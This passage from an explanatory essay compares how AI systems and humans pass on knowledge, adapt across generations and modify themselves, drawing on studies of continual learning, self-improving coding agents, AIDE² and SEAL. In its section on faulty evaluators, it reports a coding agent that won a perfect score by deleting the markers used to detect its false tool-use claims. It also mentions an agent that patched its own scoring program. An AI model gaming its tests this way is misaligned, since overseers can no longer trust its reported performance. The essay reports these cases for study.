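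Calling subliminal learning as a whole an artifact of LoRA may be too strong. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not determine whether LoRA explains the results with GPT-4.1 nano. Cloud and colleagues also found a related effect in a small image-recognition network that they trained without LoRA. Still, the results from Nief and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for models to pass on traits. Developers may not be able to remove every trait by filtering the text a teacher produces, especially if the student shares the teacher's base model.

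### What deployed instances share

Most deployed instances learn nothing permanently, because their weights stay fixed. When one solves a hard problem, the others benefit only if a person or program saves the solution where they can read it. In the Bun project, for example, up to 64 instances followed the same written guide, and in the Navier–Stokes run OpenAI's coding system passed useful ideas between groups of agents. Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in 2025, are folders of instructions and programs that an instance can open when it needs them.

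A note of 1,000 words contains about 1,300 tokens, or roughly 5,000 bits. That is a tiny fraction of the information in an exchange of weights, but an instance can read the note in about a second. A model with a different architecture can also use it, and people can check what it contains. However, the note takes up working memory and conveys only what the writer put into words.

Experience can also reach later models through training data. Developers collect records of how people use a model and train the next version on some of them. This usually takes months, but it can be much faster for a narrow task. In September 2025, the company Cursor described how it trained Tab, a model that suggests the next edit to a programmer's code. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor recorded which suggestions users accepted, trained the model on these choices and released new versions several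 times a day, so what Tab learned from some users soon reached the rest. This comes close to Hinton's description, although a central program calculated the updates from users' choices and the instances did not change their own weights.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means learning new things throughout a system's working life without losing older knowledge. In a speech covered by China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton called it one of the cores of a coming "era of experience". He contrasted this with current machine learning, which mostly transfers existing human knowledge to machines.

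The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add 1 to other numbers, then taught it to add 2. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly lost the first. The same weights store many things, so a change that improves one answer can spoil others. Developers can prevent this by mixing old examples with the new ones, but each update then takes more computation.

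*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can lose older knowledge when it learns new facts, and tests a way to reduce the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of new facts lowered a model's score on a test of older knowledge by 89%, and LoRA lowered it by 71%. The researchers then used a model with a large internal memory and updated only the few memory entries most relevant to each new fact. It learned just as many new facts, and its score on the older ones fell by only 11%.

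An 11% loss would still add up if a model went through many such updates. Frequent updates also create privacy and testing problems, because a model could learn one user's secrets or another's deliberate falsehoods and pass them on to everyone. In 2026, general-purpose models still mostly learn between versions, and their instances rely on notes in the meantime. Bostrom's hourly synchronisation therefore reasonably describes what copies could do with better learning methods, but not how today's chatbots work.

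### Language, schooling and writing

People learn continually, but they can share what they learn only slowly. Suppose a pupil spends 1,000 hours a year at school for 13 years and takes in 10 bits per second throughout:

13,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 468,000,000 bits

That is about 59 megabytes, which a 100-gigabit link could carry in about five milliseconds. The calculation is only a rough guide to how much teachers can tell their pupils, because it leaves out most of what pupils see and hear, as well as what they learn by practising.

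The advantage of this channel is that the two brains don't have to match. Hinton, quoted in the notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton*, says that a learner who trusts a teacher tries to change their own connections so that they might do the same things as the teacher. This works between people of different ages and backgrounds, and writing extends it to people who never meet. Schools still used Euclid's *Elements*, written around 300 BC, as a geometry textbook in the nineteenth century.

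A good teacher can also find out what a pupil has misunderstood and explain it differently. Kurt VanLehn reviewed experiments on tutoring in 2011 and found that it raised results by about 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring, which would move an average student ahead of nearly 79% of an untutored group. Averaging weights involves no such adjustment, because the copies are already the same.

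Some skills are hard to put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None of the laboratories he visited succeeded using published articles alone, and all the successful ones had been in personal contact with people who had already built the laser. The written accounts left out details that the builders did not know were important.

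AI agents face the same limit when they leave notes for each other. But written language can pass knowledge between models from different companies, whose weights nobody could usefully average, and between models and people.

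## How quickly can each kind of system change from one generation to the next?

How fast a population changes depends on how long a generation lasts and how much changes in each one. Human genes change slowly because people take decades to have children and little changes in each generation, since mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. AI developers release new models every few months and choose most of the changes deliberately. But some living things evolve much faster than humans, and human culture changes much faster than human genes.

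### The spread of a useful gene

In *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023) estimate that a human generation lasted 26.9 years on average, with fathers averaging 30.7 years old at conception and mothers 23.2. The mix of mutation types that parents pass on changes with their age. The researchers measured this change in 1,247 Icelandic families, then used it to infer the ages of past parents from 25.3 million genetic variants whose time of origin other researchers had estimated.

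The overall average generation time is better supported than the differences between populations. Wang and colleagues also report that the ancestors of Europeans and Asians had generations of 20 or 21 years, much shorter than those of Africans' ancestors. *Limited role of generation time changes* argues that parents' ages explain little of the historical shift in mutation types, so the differences between populations may partly have other causes. But *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments* cites an earlier estimate of 26 to 30 years, made by a different method, which agrees with the overall average.

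Natural selection works by making some gene variants more common than others. Suppose a useful variant accounts for one in 10,000 copies of a gene, and each copy leaves 5% more copies in the next generation than the older version does. The ratio of new to old copies then grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation. To rise from 1 in 10,000 to 99% takes:

(ln 9,999 + ln 99) / ln 1.05 = 283 generations

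At 26.9 years per generation, a human gene variant with a 5% reproductive advantage would take about 7,600 years to spread. With a 1% advantage, it would take about 37,000 years. An advantage of 5% is large for a human gene. The variant that lets many European adults digest milk had one of the strongest known advantages, and it still took several thousand years to become common.

The calculation also leaves out the period when a variant is most likely to be lost. A new variant starts as a single copy, and its carrier may have no children or may not pass it on. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a variant with a 5% advantage has about a one-in-ten chance of surviving this stage.

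Selection can act faster when a population already contains useful variation in many genes. When researchers raised chickens from a 1957 line and a 2005 commercial line on the same feed, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much after 56 days. Breeders produced most of that difference in under 50 years by choosing which birds reproduced.

### Fast evolution in microbes and immune cells

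Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 283 generations in less than four days. Large populations also produce far more mutations for selection to act on. At about 0.003 mutations per copied genome, a billion *E. coli* cells produce about 3 million new mutations each time they all divide. Their genome has about 4.6 million bases, each of which can change into three others, so there are about 14 million possible single-base changes. Five rounds of division produce roughly that many mutations. Bacteria can also pass genes directly to one another, which helps resistance to antibiotics spread between species.

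Complex changes can still take a long time. The biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* in 1988, and they have since passed 75,000 generations, which would take humans about two million years. Citrate was always available, but only one population evolved the ability to feed on it in the presence of oxygen, and this took about 31,000 generations.

Evolution also happens quickly inside the human body. During an infection, some immune cells mutate their antibody genes about a million times faster than normal, and the cells with the best-binding antibodies multiply. This improves the antibodies within weeks, but the mutated genes do not enter eggs or sperm, so children do not inherit them.

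### Culture and Lamarckian inheritance

Lamarckian inheritance means passing on traits acquired during a lifetime. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed in 1809 that organs grow stronger with use and weaker with disuse, and that offspring inherit these changes. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, note that Charles Darwin accepted a version of this idea. Biologists later rejected it because they found no way for changes in the body to reach the inherited genes. Research on epigenetic inheritance, in which cells pass on differences without changes in their DNA sequence, has reopened the discussion but has not revealed a way for children to inherit what their parents learned.

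Culture gets around this limit. People teach skills to their children and to others of their own generation, and they can deliberately improve a method before passing it on. Thomsen and Rasmussen estimate that human genes evolve over thousands of years, while technology may change over tens of years or less. The first powered aeroplane flew in 1903, and people landed on the Moon in 1969, less than two and a half generations later.

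Some researchers call cultural evolution partly Lamarckian, but others disagree. The term is hard to apply, partly because a person can combine ideas from many sources and change them at any time, so an idea has no clear parents or offspring.

The term "Lamarckian inheritance" fits AI models better, as long as the genotype includes the weights, because a fine-tuned model starts with what its parent learned in training. Thomsen and Rasmussen compare Lamarckian and Darwinian inheritance in a self-driving car. They call the evolution of the car's physical parts Darwinian because owners can only replace a part with another of the same design, while developers can update the software at any time.

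Learning can also speed up evolution without being inherited. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that animals able to learn a useful behaviour survive more often, which gives natural selection time to favour genes that make the behaviour easier. Thomsen and Rasmussen compared Baldwinian, Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution in a simulation where each agent was a string of bits. Agents whose strings matched the environment better gathered more resources and could replicate sooner. Lamarckian agents adapted fastest when learning used few resources or the environment changed quickly. Darwinian agents did best when learning used many resources or the environment changed slowly, because the learners were spending resources on an ability they rarely needed. Baldwinian agents usually came in between.

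### How often new AI models appear

AI model generations have no fixed length, but the time between releases is a rough measure. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the main text and reasoning models released by seven companies, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Period | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 8 | 38 days |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days |
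| First half of 2026 | 23 | 8 days |

These are gaps between releases by any of the seven companies. In the first half of 2026, each company released a model about every 55 days on average. The count also depends on which models Segreto considered important enough to include. Companies often release an improved version of an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

Another measure is how long the best model stays ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. It notes that short leads also reflect stronger competition,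 so they do not prove that the technology is improving faster.

The scores suggest that progress sped up in 2024 and has been steady since. Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. This speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. Releases became more frequent over the same period while the score rose steadily, so the average gain from one release to the next has probably shrunk.

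New abilities also spread quickly between developers. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A useful gene spreads only through inheritance, but a rival company can learn from published research, train on another model's outputs or solve the same problem independently. Models with similar overall scores can still differ in particular abilities.

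### How fast algorithms improve

Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, based partly on image recognition. Researchers measured how much computation later systems needed to match AlexNet, a leading neural network from 2012. A more recent estimate for modern models is about sixfold a year.

At threefold a year, the computation needed for a fixed result halves about every seven and a half months. At sixfold, it halves in under five. The difference adds up over time:

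3⁵ = 243

6⁵ = 7,776

After five years, the higher estimate gives an improvement 32 times larger than the lower one. A forecast that relies on algorithmic progress is therefore very uncertain, even if the trend continues unchanged.

Most of the improvement came from many small changes and only a little from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Developers usually test a change on small models before using it in an expensive training run. Natural selection also accumulates small improvements, but it has no equivalent of these small-scale tests, because it can act on a mutation only once a living thing carries it.

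Prices have fallen even faster. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, or 13 on another set of tests. These figures also reflect price competition and better ways to run models, so they probably overstate the improvement in the algorithms alone.

Ability improves more slowly than computation gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, the amount available after adjusting for better algorithms, grows tenfold each year. If every further gain in ability needs several times more computing than the last, even that growth will produce only steady progress. The steady rise in Epoch's index fits that pattern, but the size of a point is partly arbitrary, and one point could matter more at the top of the index than at the bottom.

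### What slows AI development

Large training runs take months, and developers don't know whether their decisions worked until they see the results. New chip designs arrive only every year or two. Smaller changes, such as fine-tuning a model or editing its instructions, avoid most of these delays.

Testing also takes time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then tuned and tested it for about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. A developer that waited that long today would probably see several models overtake the current leader before it released its own, so short leads put pressure on developers to test less.

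The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Unlike the makers of a new drug, these developers do not have to wait for official approval before release.

Developers could also run short of good training data, although Genewein and colleagues think data from a model's own experience in simulations and the real world may replace some of it. They think effective computing power could grow 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, but current methods could also reach their limits by then.

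### Measuring the cost of poor adaptation

In a 1991 essay, the scientist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin argued that artificial organisms might eventually take over from humans in directing their own evolution. According to Lo and Zhao's summary, Farmer and Belin expected this evolution to be far faster than biological evolution, because the organisms would pass on acquired traits directly and design new ones.

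Lo and Zhao compare the speeds using a mathematical model based on 2011 work by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo. In each generation, every member of a large population chooses action *a* or action *b*. Action *a* succeeds with probability p, and otherwise *b* succeeds. Members who chose the successful action each have m offspring, and the rest have none. The same action succeeds for everyone in a generation, so a population that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* succeeded.

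If each member chooses *a* with probability f, the population grows by a factor of mf when *a* succeeds and m(1 − f) when *b* does. These factors multiply over the generations, so long-run growth depends on their average logarithm:

I(f) = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Long-run growth is highest when f equals p. If *a* succeeds 90% of the time, the population grows fastest when 90% of its members choose *a*. The other 10% keep the population alive when *b* succeeds.

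Lo and Zhao define growth regret as the growth that a population loses by behaving differently. It is the difference I(p) − I(f), in which ln m cancels:

R(f) = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the probabilities in the environment with those in the population's behaviour. Repeatedly betting according to the wrong probabilities slows the growth of a gambler's money in the same way.

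If the best value of f is 0.9 and the actual value is 0.5, the regret is:

0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37

A population with the best behaviour would typically grow 1.44 times as fast per generation, and after ten generations it would be about 40 times as large. Most of the loss comes from the part of the gap farthest from the best behaviour. At f = 0.8, the gap is a quarter as wide, but the regret is 0.037, about a tenth as large. Close to the best behaviour, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.

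### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the environment changes permanently. A few members of the population already behave in the way that is best for the new conditions, while the rest behave in the way that used to be best. The population can adapt in three ways, all of which involve natural selection.

In Darwinian adaptation, each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour. The adapted lineage becomes more common because it grows faster, by an amount Δ equal to the other lineage's regret under the new conditions. The logarithm of the ratio between the two lineages rises by Δ per generation on average, much as in the gene example above. Regret eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−2Δ) per generation.

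If the adapted lineage starts with a very small share q, the time needed grows roughly as ln(1 / q) / Δ. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. If nobody starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

Under Lamarckian adaptation, members of the poorly adapted lineage also learn, closing a fraction λ of the gap to the best behaviour each generation and passing on the improvement. Regret eventually falls at a rate of −2 ln(1 − λ), and the time needed has an upper limit no matter how rare the adapted lineage is at first.

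In agent-directed adaptation, an agent first creates n variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best one, and the agent then learns as in the Lamarckian case. This search increases the rate by 2G, where G is the average gain from the best variant, measured on a logarithmic scale. The agent can choose n, which gives it some control over how fast it adapts.

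Lo and Zhao simulated a change in the best probability from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 was already adapted, learning closed 10% of the gap per generation, and a variant could close up to 50%. The table gives the average number of generations needed to reduce regret to a given share of its starting value.

| Remaining regret | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
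|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The seed penalty causes most of the Darwinian delay. In this example, the advantage Δ is 0.081, so the adapted lineage needs about 114 generations to grow from one member in 10,000 to half the population.

Lamarckian adaptation is not always faster than Darwinian adaptation. Lo and Zhao prove that it has the higher long-run rate if learning is effective enough:

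λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the simulation, learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation, and it closes 10%. If the best behaviour had changed from 0.5 to 0.9 instead, Δ would be 0.37 and learning would have to close more than 31%.

Slow learning can delay adaptation. When learning closed only 1% of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population took 223 generations to reduce regret to 1%, compared with 145 for the Darwinian one. As the poorly adapted lineage slowly improves, the better adapted one loses its growth advantage, so natural selection weakens long before learning has closed the gap. Thomsen and Rasmussen found that Darwinian evolution can also win when learning reduces the number of offspring, which it does not do in Lo and Zhao's model.

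Shorter generations would widen the difference in calendar time. At 26.9 years per generation, 145 generations take 3,900 years. If an AI system completed one round of improvement every seven weeks, 6.2 rounds would take about ten months. The comparison is only an illustration, because Lo and Zhao chose the numbers in their simulation rather than measuring them in people or AI systems.

### How much more variants help

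Making more variants always speeds up adaptation in this model, but with diminishing returns. The size of the gain depends on ρ, the largest fraction of the gap that one variant can close. If a variant can close the whole gap, the average gain is:

G = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

Ten variants give a gain of 2.9 and 10,000 give 9.8, so a thousand times as many variants give only a little over three times the gain. The gain grows without limit as variants are added, but slowly.

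On harder problems, even the best variant closes only part of the gap. If ρ is the largest share a variant can close, the gain cannot exceed −ln(1 − ρ). When ρ is one half, that limit is 0.69, and a single variant already provides 0.31. In the simulation above, reducing regret to 1% took 6.2 generations with one variant, 3.9 with ten and about 3.7 with twenty.

The best number of variants therefore depends on their cost. Lo and Zhao assume that a round of learning costs one unit and each variant costs c, and they look for the number that minimises:

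(1 + cn) / (−2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G)

When learning closes 10% of the gap per generation and each variant has a cost of 0.05, the best number of variants is nine if a single variant can close the whole gap, five if it can close half and three if it can close a fifth. If a variant can close only 0.5% of the gap, the agent should not search. Better learning reduces the need for search. When learning closes 60% of the gap per generation, the best numbers fall to seven, two and one.

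An agent that cares only about speed should make as many variants as its resources allow, provided it can test them in parallel. Lo and Zhao use OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. The example fits only loosely, because those agents shared ideas during the work, while in the model every variant is an independent random attempt. Sharing might let a large group make progress that no single attempt could, or it might lead many agents into the same mistake.

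### Faster progress towards the wrong target

So far, the evaluator has picked the variant that is truly best. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, so that both search and learning move the agent towards a behaviour that isn't the best. The agent still improves just as fast by the evaluator's measure, and making more variants still speeds it up. But its true regret no longer falls to zero and instead settles at the regret of the behaviour that the evaluator rates highest.

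Suppose the best value is 0.9, the agent starts at 0.5 and the evaluator's target is 0.8. True regret falls from 0.37 to about 0.04, so the agent improves despite the evaluator's error. If the target is 0.3 instead, true regret rises from 0.37 to 0.79. In both cases, regret measured against the evaluator's target falls towards zero, so a reader could not tell from the scores alone which agent was getting worse.

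Early results can also be misleading. If the best behaviour lies between the agent's starting point and the evaluator's target, the agent improves until it reaches that behaviour, then gets worse as it moves past it. An independent test during the first few rounds could show real improvement without revealing the later decline.

In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population, because reproduction depends on what succeeds and not on the evaluator's score. The adapted lineage keeps the right behaviour and outgrows the misled one. This correction is slow when the target is only slightly wrong, because the adapted lineage then has only a small advantage. With a target of 0.8, the advantage settles at 0.037 per generation, so an adapted lineage that began as one member in 10,000 would need roughly 250 generations to reach half the population. The misled lineage would be close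 to its target within a few generations.

This correction also requires that some members have kept the right behaviour and that real outcomes determine which members reproduce. AI development may meet neither condition. If developers all used the same flawed test to choose their next models, they might discard every better alternative, and customers might not notice the fault.

Lo and Zhao point to a coding agent that received a perfect score by removing the markers the evaluation used to detect false claims about using tools. The agent's score improved even though it still made such claims.

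### What the two-action model can show

In the model, faster adaptation does not necessarily produce better results, because an agent that searches more effectively reaches its evaluator's target sooner whether or not that target is right. This holds regardless of the particular numbers, for any process that repeatedly keeps whatever scores best and can get close to the highest score.

The ranking of speeds is less informative about real AI systems, because part of it follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, agent-directed adaptation includes everything in the Lamarckian version and adds a search in which every variant moves towards the target. Real changes to an AI system often make it worse, and tests sometimes pick the wrong version by chance. Adding harmful variants and unreliable tests to the model would reduce the benefit of search, and could remove it if testing required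 a lot of resources.

A single probability also cannot represent the many abilities and tendencies of an AI model. Fixing one fault in a real system may create another, so there may be no single gap that gets steadily smaller. Lo and Zhao measure time in rounds of improvement, but their model omits the training time, chips and safety tests that determine how long a round takes.

The model could underestimate how quickly a system that gets better at improving itself will change, because it keeps the effectiveness of learning, the reach of each variant and the number of variants fixed from one generation to the next. Lo and Zhao leave the effects of such feedback to later research.

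Human developers can also correct a bad test, which never happens in the model. How well this works depends on how soon they check. With one variant per round and the numbers from the simulation, an agent covers about 90% of the distance to a wrong target in six rounds. If each round took seven weeks, that would take 42 weeks, so a developer who reviewed the test once a year would find the fault after the agent had covered most of the distance.

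## How far can people and AI systems modify themselves?

A system modifies itself when it changes its own code, weights, body or genome, or directs such a change. People modify themselves mostly by learning, and nobody can directly edit the connections in their own brain. An AI system's code and weights are files, so any program with permission to write to them can make precise changes to them. In experiments so far, AI systems have mainly rewritten the code around a model. People chose the tests and usually left the model's weights unchanged.

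### Learning, drugs and brain stimulation

Learning changes the brain physically. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire scanned trainee London taxi drivers before and after the three or four years they spent memorising the city's streets. Part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, had grown in those who qualified, but not in those who failed or in people who never trained. The trainees chose what to study, but they couldn't control which neural connections changed. Bostrom, in the passage reprinted by AI Impacts, notes that detailed connections can change within days, while much of the brain's architecture changes slowly or not at all after birth.

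Drugs work faster but affect huge numbers of cells at once. Caffeine, for example, blocks the receptors for a chemical that makes people sleepy. It can make a tired person more alert for a few hours, but it can't give them new knowledge or skills.

Electrical stimulation is more local. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that can reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and doctors adjust the current afterwards. Even a small electrode affects many cells around it, so doctors can't use it to write a particular memory or skill.

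Setting individual synapses, the connections between nerve cells, would require finding each one and measuring its strength. People have no conscious access to their synapses, and electron microscopes can show synapse size only in dead tissue. In a 2014 experiment on rats, Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues created a fear memory, removed it by weakening the synapses of one nerve pathway with pulses of light, and restored it with a different pattern of pulses. They first had to use a virus to make the cells sensitive to light, and they changed the whole pathway rather than selected synapses.

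### Gene editing in patients and embryos

The state of the art in personalised gene editing is a treatment that doctors in Philadelphia designed for one baby, KJ Muldoon, and reported in May 2025. KJ lacked a working version of a liver enzyme that helps to clear ammonia from the blood. Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues took about six months to develop an editor that corrects one wrong letter in his DNA. They packed the instructions for making the editor into tiny fat particles, which collect in the liver, and gave him three infusions. KJ could then eat more protein and needed less medicine. The doctors did not call him cured. They don't know how many of his cells carry the correction, because they avoided the risk of a liver biopsy.

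The brain is a much harder target for gene editing than the liver. Its blood vessels keep out most large particles, and a corrected gene in an adult neuron would not rebuild connections that formed years earlier. Mental abilities also depend on many genes. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) notes that single-letter differences in DNA explain only a small percentage of the variation in IQ scores.

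Germline editing changes eggs, sperm or early embryos, so that a child's whole body, including its own eggs or sperm, can carry the edit. It can't change the parents, because an adult has trillions of cells, each with its own copy of the genome, and an edit to the eggs or sperm leaves the others as they were. The first person it affects is a child who had no part in the decision, and each further round of editing takes another generation. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits differed between cells. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

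### Pearce's case that biology will rewrite itself

Pearce argues that people will eventually redesign themselves as thoroughly as software can. He expects germline engineering to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to produce greatly enhanced minds, but thinks editing the genes of living people would be faster. He predicts that later this century amateur "biohackers" will change single genes, then groups of genes, and eventually hundreds. Because edits last, unlike the effects of a drug, improvements could accumulate, and smarter people could design better edits.

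Pearce expects people to use AI to simulate genetic edits before trying them, so progress in AI would also speed up progress in biology. Most users wouldn't need to understand raw DNA, because software would handle the details. He therefore expects humans and AI to merge gradually, and thinks it premature to assume that machines will replace people.

One of Pearce's own examples shows how hard it would be for people to improve themselves by editing their genes. Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B, which helped them learn, but the mice also seemed to become more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the edit might want a second one to dull the pain, and that edit would have side effects of its own. Pearce accepts that such complications would multiply, that proper trials in long-lived humans would take decades, and that ethics committees would probably reject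 many of them, but he expects people to experiment anyway.

Nothing in biology rules out what Pearce describes, but his feedback loop would probably be slow. A person can test only one combination of edits at a time, may wait years for the result, and can't go back to an earlier version of their body.

### Four levels of change in an AI system

Software removes these obstacles. Bostrom points out that researchers with an emulated brain could add neurons to one area, or make them more excitable, and see what happened. Sotala imagines a digital mind that makes thousands or millions of copies of itself, each with a different change, tests them over a long period and deletes the ones that did not improve.

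Both wrote about hypothetical minds. Today's AI systems can change at four levels. One is the scaffold, the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

| What changes | Who can change it today | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and context | Users, operators and the instance itself | Instances that read the notes |
| Scaffold code | Developers, and agents with permission to edit it | Instances that run the new code |
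| Weights | Anyone with the file, and customers of fine-tuning services | Instances of the new version |
| Design of a successor | Developers, with AI systems doing part of the work | A new model |

An AI instance changes its later behaviour whenever it saves a plan and rereads it. Programs can also improve a system's instructions by trial and error. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a method called GEPA that does this and can produce larger gains than reinforcement learning. This level of self-modification is the easiest to check because people can read and delete notes and instructions. However, better instructions help only if the model can already follow them.

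### The Darwin Gödel Machine

At the second level, a coding agent edits the program that runs it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The system started with one simple agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studied records of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. If the resulting agent could still edit code, it joined the archive.

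After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Improvements in later agents included the ability to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

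Choosing the highest scorer among many agents favours lucky ones, so part of the gain on the original tasks could be chance. But the best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent's model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model.

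The experiment also tested whether having the agents improve themselves helped. In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes. Its offspring improved at first, but progress soon tapered off. Another version kept only the latest working agent and also did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their parents.

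The agents never changed the model's weights, the rules for choosing parents or the tests. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the best agent still scored below the leading commercial systems of the time.

Other researchers have since loosened some of these restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley–Gödel Machine uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descent to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) adds that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces their changes.

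### AIDE²

AIDE², from Weco AI, a company that sells research agents, applies self-modification to AI research. It has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees one set of scores while it works. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code and keeps the new version only if it gets a higher average score on hidden tests. The inner agent's budget is fixed, so a new version can't win by using more resources.

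Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two other complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the human-designed one on four outside benchmarks. One of these involved improving a weather model, a kind of task that was not in the selection tests.

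Some of the changes affected how the agent divided its effort. The first version kept refining its best solution, while the final one switched between five strategies and periodically tried a new strategy on the best solution so far. The final version also replaced the full history of its work with a short summary, which typically made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the outside tests and found that one addition, meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, had never changed a choice.

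In one rewrite, the agent patched its own scoring program, which failed on every case if a single case failed. The patch fixed a real problem, but an agent that can change its own test could also make the test easier. Developers who want to rely on the scores therefore need to prevent the agent from editing the scoring program.

The experiment is weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system is better at making the next improvement. During the eight-day run, the human-designed agent wrote all the rewrites, including those of agents it had already improved. Srikanth and colleagues then put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed one, in three runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent could do the job, but the test didn't show that it did it better. The models and the rule for accepting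 changes stayed the same throughout.

### Models that write their own training data

A deployed instance normally can't change its own weights, and could do so only if someone gave it access to them and to the training tools. The model's developer can change them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change their copy. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights.

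*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes some of its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a list of statements that follow from it. A program fine-tunes the model on these statements, then asks it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. If the answers improve, the self-edit counts as a success. The program then trains the model to produce more self-edits like the successful ones, so the model gradually gets better at writing them.

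The researchers tested SEAL with a model of 7 billion weights.

| Training for a single passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's untrained self-edits | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL, after learning to write self-edits | 47.0% |

The small model's notes were slightly more useful for its own training than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Training beyond two rounds added little.

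In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%, or from 8 to 29 out of 40. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with suitable training.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites the scaffold. SEAL's self-edits could only supply training data and settings to a fixed update procedure, and the researchers chose the questions used to judge success. SEAL is therefore more like a student who writes their own notes than one who redesigns their brain. It also suffered from catastrophic forgetting, with its answers about earlier passages gradually getting worse as it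 learned new ones.

### AlphaEvolve and the design of successors

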